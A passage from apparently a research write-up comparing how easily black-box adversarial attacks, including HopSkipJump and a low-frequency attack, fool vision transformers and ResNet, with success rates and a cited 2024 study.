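| GC ViT | Transformer | 21.2% |

The plain ViT was the easiest to fool, and the other two transformers, GC ViT and Swin, were by far the hardest. HopSkipJump, whose standard version does not favour low frequencies, also did worse on those two, scoring 96.7% on ViT, 82.8% on GC ViT and 70.3% on Swin. The low-frequency attack's score dropped more, which could mean that Swin and GC ViT are less sensitive to low frequencies than ViT is. It could also mean that a weaker attack loses more effectiveness on a harder network.

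*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) found a different order, in which ResNet-50 was harder to fool than three sizes of DeiT and the smallest Swin. An attacker who knows only that the target is a transformer therefore has little basis for choosing a tile size.
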